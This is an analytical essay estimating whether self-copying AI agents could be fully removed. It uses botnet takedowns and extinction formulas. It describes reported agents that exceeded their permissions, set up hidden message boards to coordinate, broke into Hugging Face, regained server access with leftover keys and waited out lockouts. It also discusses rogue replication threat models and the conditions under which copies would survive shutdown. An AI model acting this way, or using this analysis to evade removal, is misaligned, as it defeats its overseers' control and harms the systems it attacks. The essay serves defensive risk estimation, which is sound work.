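CrowdStrike says that the operator has lost contact with all of the more than 15,000 infected machines, but that the malware on them remains active and their owners need to remove it. Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, without any help from its operator, so nothing in the operation stops it from infecting more machines. The operation may have almost completely disrupted the crime, but it has hardly begun to remove the copies.

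Sality's operator probably has a worse chance of recovery than Aisuru's, because Sality has no way to update its own network code and a new version would have to compete with the old one for the same files. Kelihos, an earlier botnet of this type, recovered much faster. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) dates the start of the action against Kelihos to 21 March 2012, and Krebs on Security relayed reports that its operators had launched a new version within hours. CrowdStrike lists another disruption of Kelihos in 2017.

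A botnet with several ways of receiving orders calls for cutting them all off at once. Glassworm, a self-replicating program that targets software developers, was reputedly unkillable because its operators posted directions for its copies on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them. It also used the BitTorrent file-sharing network. According to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*, CrowdStrike and Google cut off its channels simultaneously in May 2026.

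### Protecting machines and removing copies

These cases differ in large part because the defenders acted on different things. A patch protects the machine that installs it. According to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*, Microsoft had released a patch for WannaCry's flaw almost two months before the outbreak. The worm spread through machines without it. Installing the patch later did not remove the worm, and Mackenzie stresses that a machine infected before its owner patched it would still try to infect others. A patch therefore changes m, as noted earlier, but not s.

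Antivirus software removes copies only from machines that run it. Sophos's 5.1 million detections were all attacks that its software blocked on customers' machines. The attacks came from machines without working protection, and blocking them did not remove the malware from those machines. A detection rule can therefore catch every copy on the machines where it runs and still miss most of the population.

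Seizing control servers affects only the copies that contact those servers, and only the functions that depend on them. Emotet and PlugX copies could receive an order to delete themselves. Conficker and Sality copies lost a source of orders but kept spreading, so owners had to find and clean infected machines one at a time, which is slow. In Packet Storm's *A giant botnet behind one million malware attacks a month*, authorities say that 55% of the systems infected through Avalanche, a criminal hosting network, were still infected about a year after an international operation dismantled it.

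At that pace, half the infections disappear in about 14 months. Conficker's decline from its peak to a million machines implies that 64% to 76% of infections remained after each year, but this rate is net of new infections because the worm was still spreading. In both cases the infections disappeared largely one machine at a time, much like the independent losses in an ordinary branching process.

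### Shares, delays and returns

The table separates copies that could still spread (or at least remained in place) from copies that their operators still controlled. Each delay is the time from the malware's first known appearance to the main action against it.

| Case | Delay | Copies still spreading or in place | Copies still under control | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, first switch domain | 8–9 hours (measured) | Near 0 where copies could reach the domain (inferred) | No control servers involved in the switch | Edited versions within 2 days, millions of attacks by late 2018 (measured) |
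| Conficker, domains | 3 months (measured) | Near 1 at first, 0.07–0.2 after six years (inferred) | Near 0 (inferred) | Never went away |
| Avalanche, dismantling | About 7 years (measured) | 0.55 after about a year (measured) | Near 0 (inferred) | Not known |
| Emotet, seizure and uninstall | 6–7 years (measured) | Near 0 among copies that called in (inferred) | Near 0 (inferred) | 9–10 months after the seizure (measured) |
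| PlugX, US deletion | About 4 years (measured) | Near 0 among US copies that called in, near 1 elsewhere from this action alone (inferred) | Already near 0 (inferred) | Not known |
| Aisuru, server seizure | 19 months or more (measured) | Near 1 at first (inferred) | No orders seen for 27 days, then a third of the old rate (measured) | 27 days or sooner (measured) |
| Sality, network disruption | About 23 years (measured) | Near 1 (inferred) | Near 0 (CrowdStrike's claim) | Only five weeks of follow-up by early October 2026 |

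Most of the delays are measured, but most of the surviving shares are inferred. The only measured share of infected machines, Avalanche's 55%, describes a year of gradual cleaning rather than a single event. A surviving share of "near 0" is too vague to be much use, because leaving 1% of 1,000 copies and leaving 0.01% have nearly opposite results, as calculated earlier, and we can't tell the two apart from these cases.

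The returns had different causes, which belong in different parts of a model. Dormant copies that wake up are survivors and count towards s. Emotet's operators started again from another botnet, so the model also needs a rate at which people found new populations. Outsiders apparently edited the WannaCry file. Mackenzie infers this because the changes in the files suggested that nobody had rebuilt the worm from its source code. People who had no part in creating a population can therefore revive it if they can get the program.

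The cases are less informative about δ, the rate of shared removals. Microsoft took down the first Kelihos botnet in September 2011, about six months before the March 2012 action, and another disruption followed in 2017. Aisuru went quiet after its exposure and lost its servers 18 months later, while Sality appears to have gone more than two decades without a comparable disruption. By comparison, the removals every 30 days in the earlier examples are very frequent. Malware takedowns usually need investigators and sometimes courts in several countries, so a company acting on its own service could presumably be much quicker.

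### Uncertain counts and selective publicity

Even estimates of how many machines were affected before a takedown can be off by a factor of ten. Kryptos Logic wrote in an article that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the kill switch took effect, but said in testimony published by House Science Committee Democrats that one to two million may have been affected. TechCentral reports that Hutchins remembered seeing 5,000 or 6,000 machines connect as soon as he registered the domain and 200,000 within an hour, but these were only the copies that looked up the domain.

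Investigators usually estimate the number of infected machines by counting internet addresses. The count can be too low because a whole office may share one address, or too high because many home connections change address. Kryptos Logic counted about 727,000 addresses over two weeks and concluded that millions of machines were using them. Sekoia's count for PlugX was too high. It saw about 2.5 million addresses in six months, but at most 100,000 connected on any one day.

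Lifetime totals cause a worse problem. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports Europol's figures of up to a million machines at Sality's peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime. CircleID rightly warns that these describe historical reach. The fall from the peak to the 15,000 machines of August 2026 came before the takedown, which left the malware in place, so it can't be used to estimate s. Dividing 15,000 by a million would wrongly give s = 1.5%, low enough to meet the earlier condition for certain extinction.

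The same mistake is possible with SocksEscort, a network of hijacked home routers that authorities shut down in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026) reports 369,000 devices over 16 years, but about 8,000 routers in February 2026. The 16-year total is about 46 times the number of devices the shutdown could have affected.

The choice of cases is biased too. Police and security companies announce operations that worked, usually on the same day, and have less reason to announce that a botnet came back. Their announcements tend to list what the defenders seized, but s depends on what they missed. Somebody published later counts for the Aisuru and Avalanche operations, and both look less complete than a first-day announcement would suggest. I therefore expect a list of press releases to make coverage look too high.

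This literature is also biased in the other direction, because a worm that somebody wiped out after it had infected forty machines would hardly appear in it. The famous cases had thousands or millions of copies before anyone acted, on machines whose owners mostly didn't know about them. Ten copies on ten known machines would be far easier to remove completely, so the delays and surviving shares of famous botnets could be too high for a very small population that defenders discover early.

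### Does identical code mean that everything goes at once?

The intuition behind the claim is sound but limited. Identical programs respond the same way to the same input, and as far as anyone has reported, every original copy of WannaCry that looked up the domain and got an answer quit. Registering that one domain could therefore stop hundreds of thousands of copies without anyone having to find a separate weakness in each.

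But the copies didn't all get the same input. Some were behind a firewall that blocked the domain, and some PlugX machines were outside the country whose court had issued the warrants. Machines, networks and laws can differ in these ways even when the code is identical. No single action in these cases demonstrably removed every copy, even though the cases include a worm with an off switch and a spying tool with a delete command.

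Copies don't need identical code to share a fate, either. Sality changes its own form as it infects files, so two copies may look different to a virus scanner, and its two networks used incompatible versions of the protocol with different keys. But all the copies trusted any machine that answered correctly, and CrowdStrike could exploit this throughout both networks. To estimate c, the probability of a total removal, it is useful to ask whether every copy depends on something that defenders can reach and withdraw.

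By that test, a hosted copy of an AI agent is in a weaker position than any of this malware, because it can't take its next step without the provider's model. A weight-carrying copy is more like Conficker or Sality, which could carry on without their operators. If nobody can send it a command to stop, defenders have to find and clean the machines it runs on. The best measured figure for such cleanup comes from Avalanche, where 55% of the machines were still infected after a year.

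## Estimate coverage and speed from action taken against AI agents

In principle, a provider can stop every hosted copy of its model with one decision. The best-documented test of this came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was in about as good a position as a defender can have, because it controlled the model, most of the machines and the logs. But the attack came after OpenAI had already cleaned up once, and OpenAI was still finding a version of the main model in use ten days after the alarm that exposed the agents.

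### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August 2026, describe the incident. METR studies what AI agents can and tend to do, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors, so their counts are approximate.

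From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied their software packages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

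OpenAI started all these agents itself, so we can't use the incident to estimate an offspring mean. We can still learn about removal from it, because the agents shared much of what self-copying agents might share. They shared a package server, a message board, stolen Hugging Face credentials, and an account at another company where they stored files.

They also behaved alike once they had read the same messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them ever used the board, even though they all had identical parameters. Whether an agent used it depended in large part on its task. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

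### Five interruptions

| Date | Action | What it stopped | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI replaced the package server | An earlier message board | New agents had another board by 8 July |
| 12 July | Unknown | Many agents at the same moment | The remaining agents |
| 13 July | Hugging Face revoked the agents' access | The attack on its systems | The agents themselves |
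| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and blocked new runs | Agents on both models in that test | The research model in other work |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI withdrew the research model | Nearly all remaining use of it | One version until 29 July, and GPT-5.6 Sol |

According to METR, OpenAI stated that the replacement in the first clean-up erased all the messages agents had been leaving on the server since May. But a new board appeared about 19 hours after the first agents in METR's dataset started running. No old agent or message had to survive for that to happen. OpenAI launched new agents, and it had trained the research model during the weeks when the old board was in use, which probably made the idea of a board familiar to the model. A calculation with s = 0 would have been correct for the board's contents but would not have predicted the new board, as with Emotet's return from another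 botnet.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped together, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, partly because it saw no agents discussing a time when many would run out of budget together. This may have been the largest simultaneous removal in the incident, and there is no evidence that a defender ordered it. An estimate of δ, the rate of shared removals, should therefore include crashes and scheduling decisions as well as deliberate shutdowns, provided that nobody restarts the agents afterwards.

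Hugging Face's lockout the next day removed access but left the agents running. One of them took the resulting error for a temporary fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained the attack. It had done so on its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents because it didn't know whose they were. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and still couldn't name the model.

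OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with OpenAI's own package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, before they had connected the runs with Hugging Face.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the agents' outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and this connected the agents to the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Tracing the attack took about a day once OpenAI was investigating its own agents, but nine days from the start of the breach.

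### How much each action covered

Coverage depends on which shared part the defender acts on, as the last two rows of the table show. Blocking ExploitGym stopped agents on both models, but only in that test. Withdrawing the research model applied to every use of it at OpenAI, but would have left the 5% of agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained in service. If 5% of 1,200 self-copying agents kept running, 60 would survive. With the running example's q of 0.669, the probability that all 60 lines die out is about three in a hundred billion.

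METR's investigation also comes closest to measuring the coverage of a detection rule against AI agents. OpenAI searched its records for traces of the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts, which METR combined with an overlapping set that OpenAI had selected earlier. To see how much the combined set missed, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board during the relevant days. OpenAI separately estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on the server.

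That is a good result for such a simple search, but the search was run afterwards, in the records of a single company that had kept nearly everything. The result also measures activity, whereas the extinction formulas need a share of agents. Agents that posted rarely could make up much more than 5% of the agents while writing less than 5% of the messages. The shutdown of the research model had a similar problem. By 23 July staff had reported that all uses of the model family were shut down, and the version they found on 29 July had little traffic.

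These two cases suggest that the copies that survive a removal tend to be quiet. The formula for a partial removal does not account for such differences between copies. Quiet copies might also reproduce more slowly, which would make extinction more likely than the formula predicts, but neither report contains evidence on whether they do.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Stopping every earlier agent would not have prevented this. In a self-copying population, such leftovers could make the next founder's first steps easier, so their effect should be counted in the offspring distribution of later founders, not in s.

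### Most of the delay came after somebody had noticed

OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July, but that interval overstates its speed because there had been earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice several warnings and to act on them.

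The discovery model from earlier, with its rates unchanged, shows how much the starting point matters.

| Delay counted from | Length | One founder reaches 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm of 19 July | 5.6 hours | 0.1% |
| Alarm of 27 June | 22 days | 71% |
| First sighting, about 26 May | 54 days | 99.6% |

The model measures delay from the first discovery, so the lower two rows apply to an organisation that behaves as OpenAI did that summer. Staff noticed something four times, in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July and on 19 July, and only the last led to a lasting stop. This gives a very rough estimate of one in four for the chance that a discovery leads to a removal. The estimate is probably too low for providers in general, because an incident stopped at the first sighting would not have produced two long public reports.

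OpenAI has since set much shorter response targets. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect concerning activity. In the most severe cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, which suggests that in July it had no quick way to do this across the company. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It makes this claim with hindsight, however, and the monitors read the model's reasoning, which an outside defender usually can't see.

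A provider can also change what its agents do without stopping any of them. When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and surrounding program it uses for ChatGPT customers, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. If a change of this kind reduced successful copying by even a fifth, the offspring mean in the running example would drop from 1.1 to 0.88 and every line would eventually die out. Breaking into a server isn't the same as copying, though, so we can't assume that copying would also fall by a factor of 100.

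### Pauses, suspensions and bans

In September 2026 OpenAI decided on its own to pause tool use for its most capable models. Such a pause halts agents even if the model can still answer questions. The pause would not have stopped an agent running on a weaker OpenAI model or another company's model.

Copies may carry on after a pause ends. Claude Fable 5's suspension soon after its launch lasted about 18 days. A hosted copy whose files stay on a running machine could wait that long and continue when the service returned, like the agent that mistook Hugging Face's lockout for a fault. The c in the extinction formula must therefore be the probability of a lasting removal. Suppose a provider has a 90% chance of withdrawing a model, but restores it half of the time and all the copies then resume. Then c is 45%, and the other half of the withdrawals only delay growth.

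Copies can outlast a suspension only if somebody keeps paying for the machine and the program retries after an error instead of exiting. Copies with the same retry setting would probably all wait or all exit, so dormancy may be a shared fate.

Bans on individual accounts are slower and less complete than a decision about a whole model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude's programming agent against about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, and banned accounts as it identified them.

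The removal was therefore a series of smaller removals spread over ten days, long enough for copies that doubled every five days to quadruple. Its coverage is unknown because a company can't count the accounts it failed to identify. The people behind the campaign could also still open new accounts or use another model. A ban could remove every running agent without changing the rate of new founders, so it achieves less than withdrawing a model the agents depend on.

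### Personas that outlive their model

Some chatbot personas spread when a user posts a passage that makes a chatbot take on a particular character and other users paste it into their own conversations. Adele Lopez documented many such personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), most of them on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These personas aren't self-copying agents, because people do the copying, but few other populations have depended so heavily on one hosted model.

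OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, partly because they were attached to the way the old model talked, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, but developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. Neither step was therefore a total removal in the sense of the formula.

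Users kept the passages themselves in posts and saved files, outside OpenAI's control, and some took them to other companies' chatbots. Whether a persona survives the move depends partly on how survival is defined, because another model given the same text will produce a similar character but not the same one. Nobody appears to have counted the personas before and after either withdrawal, so the episode gives no value for s. It does show that a provider may reverse a withdrawal under pressure from its own customers, a risk that botnet takedowns don't have.

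The agents in *Personality self-replicators*, which are defined by about 50 kilobytes of text, would have the same weakness. Withdrawing one model would stop every agent using it until a person or the agent's own program connected the text to another model. If a share f of copies can make this switch without human help, the surviving share is at least f. If f is only 1%, 1,000 copies would have a 3.6% chance of extinction, the same as in the earlier removal with 99% coverage.

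### Text that stops an agent

To work, an agent has to read web pages and the output of other programs. Defenders can therefore put text where an attacking agent is likely to find it, worded to make the model abandon its task. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese report that their defence worked in more than 95% of tests against automated attacks. Lee and Park's *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agent* (2025) reports success above 80% across agents built on several companies' models.

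Such text might work on copies that nobody can locate or switch off. But a copy has to encounter the text first, and copies will usually encounter it at different times. How often they would need to encounter it depends on whether they do so at the same time.

Suppose the copies double every five days and a text stops 80% of those that read it. If all the copies read it together, they would have to do so every 11.6 days to hold the population at the threshold between growth and decline. If each copy reads it independently, the average interval has to be 5.8 days. At 95% success, the intervals are 21.6 and 6.9 days. Better wording helps much less when the copies read independently, because even perfect text would have to reach each copy every 7.2 days on average.

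An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are random or confined to particular models. An 80% average could mean that the text works four times in five on every model, so a copy that escapes once may be stopped at the next encounter. But the average would also be 80% if the text always worked on four models and never on a fifth, and a population running on the fifth would be unaffected however often it read the text. The results for each model therefore matter more than the average. Both studies also measured whether an agent failed at an attack or stopped its task, not whether it stopped making copies.

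### The argument that shutdown would fail

The discussion so far covers agents that depend on someone else's service to run, and text that those agents read. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers copies that carry their own model weights, and argues that shutting them all down would be impractical if they spread across many hidden clusters of computers. The paper is about highly capable agents, which would have to earn money, obtain suitable processors, and manage their own security about as well as skilled people do.

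The number of clusters matters less than their independence. Suppose there are 100 clusters and a campaign finds each with probability 0.95. If the findings are independent, the campaign finds all of them with probability 0.6%. If all the clusters depend on one supplier or share a recognisable trace, that probability could be as high as 95%. The argument therefore depends on agents being able to run each cluster differently, not just run many of them. The July agents are weak evidence on this point. They organised work among hundreds of agents and reopened communication soon after losing it, but they relied on one server and one main board, and left traces that a simple search could find.

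On 12 October 2026, Anthropic argued that models spread across household devices would have no central off switch. This scenario requires less ability, since the models would be small and would only have to work out unfamiliar, poorly secured devices by themselves. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic expects autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, and small replicators that carry their own weights soon afterwards.

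The second date is the relevant one for shutdown, because a model that directs the spread from a server still has an off switch, as in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic also expects replicators without one to spread slowly, which partly offsets the lack of a switch. If copies take 50 days to double instead of five, they multiply by about two, rather than about 1,800, in the 54 days between OpenAI's first sighting and its lasting stop. But the extra time helps defenders only if there is some action they can eventually take.

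Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which ran the replication experiments described earlier. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he says we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, objects in the same article that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring would make the results look less frightening.

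O'Reilly's objection is mainly about whether a population gets started, which affects m. Ladish's claim is about what happens to an established population, which depends on c and s. Both could be right, since copies might rarely establish themselves on well-run networks and still be very hard to remove from badly run ones. O'Reilly's point matters most to the extinction probability when there are few copies, and Ladish's when there are thousands.

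### Different inputs for hosted and weight-carrying copies

For hosted copies, the evidence supports a high chance of near-total removal once the provider has identified the model and decided to withdraw it for good. In OpenAI's case, near-complete coverage took days from that decision, although the first stops came within hours. Removal is more likely to fail before the decision, or because someone reverses it afterwards. We can write c as the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: that the provider decides to act, that the action misses no copy able to continue, and that nobody undoes the action. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, c is about 50%, although each value is at least 0.7. We can't determine these values from the cases here, but the second should fall as more copies become able to change models.

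Coverage and speed also depend on who controls the copies. In July one company ran the agents and could stop them without asking anyone. If copies are spread across several providers, each provider must decide separately to stop them, and the first to discover them may not know that the others are affected. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, worked for days on the same incident without realising that it was the same one.

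Nobody has reported measuring an established population of weight-carrying copies in the wild, and in Anthropic's forecast from October, even small replicators of this kind are still to come. The estimate for them has to be based on malware, with a further adjustment for attackers that can change their approach, like the worm built by Guan and colleagues.

OpenAI, the original model's provider, could have done little to stop a copy already running elsewhere. After the July attack, it moved the research model's parameters into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys, but these steps only prevent anyone from starting new copies from OpenAI's files.

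## Adjust for differences between copies

When a company withdraws its model, it stops only the copies that run on that model. If half of a population runs on one company's model and half on another's, either half can continue without the other. These differences bring the extinction probability back towards the independence rule, by an amount that depends on whether they affect which copies are removed.

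### Groups with separate fates

Suppose the copies fall into k groups, and each whole group disappears with probability c, independently of the others. The probability that all k groups disappear is then cᵏ. If c = 0.9, that probability is 90% for one group, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

Usually there is also some event that hits every group. Let b be its probability. The copies' lines can die out by themselves too, so if n founders are split equally, a group that escapes removal still dies out with probability q^(n/k). Altogether,

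probability of extinction = b + (1 − b)[c + (1 − c)q^(n/k)]ᵏ.

The table uses c = 0.3 and q = 0.669, as in the earlier examples.

| Groups | 10 founders, b = 0 | 10 founders, b = 5% | 1,000 founders, b = 0 | 1,000 founders, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 34.7% | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 19.8% | 9% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 13.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

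For ten founders, the first split gives most of the reduction in the probability of dying out. Going from five groups to ten helps little, because a group of one or two founders often dies out on its own. For 1,000 founders, every further split would help greatly if the groups were independent. But with a 5% chance of an event that wipes out every group, the probability of dying out can't fall below 5%, and five groups already bring it close to that.

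Unequal groups reduce the probability of extinction less than equal groups do. If nine of the ten founders are in one group and the tenth is alone, the probability of extinction without a common event is 24.5%, compared with 15.5% for two groups of five.

We also have to count the groups separately for each action. Ten copies with different prompts and the same provider are one group if the provider withdraws its model, but may be ten groups if a detection rule matches particular wording. The floor b is the probability that all the copies are removed by an event for which they form a single group.

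### Copies that the removal misses

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population survives a deadly change because a few members happen to be resistant. Suppose a removal stops all but a share u of N copies, and the copies it misses are resistant because they differ from the rest in some way. Each founds a lasting line with probability 1 − q. If the resistant copies are scattered independently through the population, the number of lasting lines has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean Nu(1 − q). The probability of at least one is therefore

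1 − exp(−Nu(1 − q)).

For N = 1,000, u = 0.001 and q = 0.669, this probability is 1 − e^(−0.331), or about 28%. The remaining 72% is the chance of extinction, which matches the earlier result for a removal with 99.9% coverage because the arithmetic for one removal is the same whether the survivors were lucky or resistant.

Copies that survived a removal by luck are just as vulnerable to a second removal of the same kind. In the earlier example, removals every 30 days that each leave one copy in a thousand make extinction certain. Resistant survivors pass on whatever protected them, so repeating the removal does nothing to their descendants and the defender needs a different action. The edited versions of WannaCry that ignored the off switch were resistant in this way.

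Rescue becomes much more likely as the population grows. With the same u and q, its probability is 3% for 100 copies and 96% for 10,000. A population that doubles every five days grows from 100 to 10,000 copies in about 33 days.

Three complications change the 28%:

- Resistant copies may be worse at copying. If each of their two attempts succeeds with probability 0.52 instead of 0.55, their q is 0.852 and the chance of rescue falls to 14%.
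- A slow removal gives the other copies time to produce resistant offspring. If they disappear at a net rate of 0.5 a day, and each produces resistant copies at a rate of 0.0001 a day, the 1,000 copies produce 0.2 more on average, which raises the chance of rescue to 33%.
- Resistant copies may be relatives. Suppose resistance first appears by chance in about one new copy in 6,500, and descendants inherit it. A population that grows from one founder to 1,000 copies then has one resistant copy on average. But about 86% of such populations have none, and a few have a large family of them. The chance of rescue is then only about 8%.

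In the last case, shared ancestry makes the survivors' fates dependent again, a pattern that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found in bacteria in 1943. It is easy to miss because a count of resistant copies averaged over many populations would still give u = 0.001.

Nobody has measured u for AI agents, and b in the group formula is also unknown. The best evidence on whether different versions share failures comes from software engineering and, more recently, from comparisons of language models.

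### Why separately written programs fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published their model, in which separate teams tend to find the same inputs difficult, in 1985. If θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x, two programs fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. Failures are independent overall only if every input is equally difficult.

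Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B, and may find different inputs difficult. The probability that both programs fail is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Programs designed to differ can do better than independent ones when this covariance is negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

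For copies, the "input" is what defenders do. If defenders are equally likely to choose either of two campaigns, withdrawing models or cleaning machines, the outcome depends on which kinds of copies exist. Withdrawing models removes a group of hosted copies with probability 90% and a group of weight-carrying copies with probability 10%, and cleaning machines reverses those probabilities. Each group then has a 50% chance of removal. Two groups of hosted copies both disappear with probability 41%, compared with 25% if their removals were independent. One hosted and one weight-carrying group both disappear with probability only 9%. The advantage of having both kinds depends on defenders choosing one campaign. If they carry out both, and the campaigns succeed or fail independently, each group disappears with probability 91% and both do with probability 83%.

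John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

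Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. Some students had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual inputs. Algirdas Avižienis and other advocates of multi-version programming disputed whether the students' work fairly represented the method, and Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. The 2026 experiment with coding agents mentioned earlier found a smaller excess, just under fourfold.

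The tenfold excess is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that the probability of extinction has a floor. Extinction requires all the groups to fail, and no input in the experiment caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. Pairs of versions can fail together far more often than independence predicts without all the versions ever failing at once. The tests also measured programming mistakes on random inputs, whereas a defender chooses an action because it may affect many copies.

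### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Companies train their models separately, but on overlapping text and with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

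Changing supplier removes only part of this similarity. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard, a shared company adds about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture about 8, on top of a base of roughly 40%, so about a third of the agreement beyond chance goes away when two models have neither in common. More accurate models also agree more, after allowing for company and architecture. Counting groups by brand may also overstate the variety. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer would count as two groups, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

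These agreement rates leave out questions that only one of the models got wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. The hiring simulation in the same paper is a closer analogue of extinction. Each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% doesn't measure shared error alone. But the extinction calculation has the same problem, since copies that are easy for one defender to find may be easy for all.

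Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) address the joint failures more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

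For two models with the same failure probability c, κ is the correlation between their failures, and both fail with probability c² + κc(1 − c). If two groups each had a 30% chance of being removed and their removals had a correlation of 0.5, both would disappear with probability 19.5%, compared with 9% if the removals were independent.

Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers, not only its first choice. A score of zero still means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. More capable models also make more similar mistakes by this measure. The older measure is arguably the better guide for removals, because two groups are both gone even if defenders removed them for different reasons. Whether the wrong answers match matters more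 for a detection rule, which relies on a shared feature.

There is no formal replication from 2026, but a benchmark from October supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If failures were independent, that figure would require the other 14 models to be wrong about 88% of the time each, and their majority vote would almost never have been right. Using 15 different models instead of the best one alone therefore cut the failure rate about sixfold, from 9.5% to 1.6%, but independent failures would have cut it to almost zero.

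Shared mistakes on examination questions are weak evidence that models will be removed together, because a provider can withdraw its model whatever mistakes it makes, and two models with identical mistakes may run on different companies' servers. The studies are most relevant to behaviour, such as whether one detection rule, or one piece of text that stops an agent, would work on several models. They suggest that groups defined by model are far from independent in this respect, and perhaps even less independent among models capable enough to copy themselves. However, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both studied models that are now more than a year old.

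Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a single adversarial prompt or unusual situation could make every agent in a system fail at once. For organisations that use several agents to check each other's work, it recommends varying the models, training methods and prompts.

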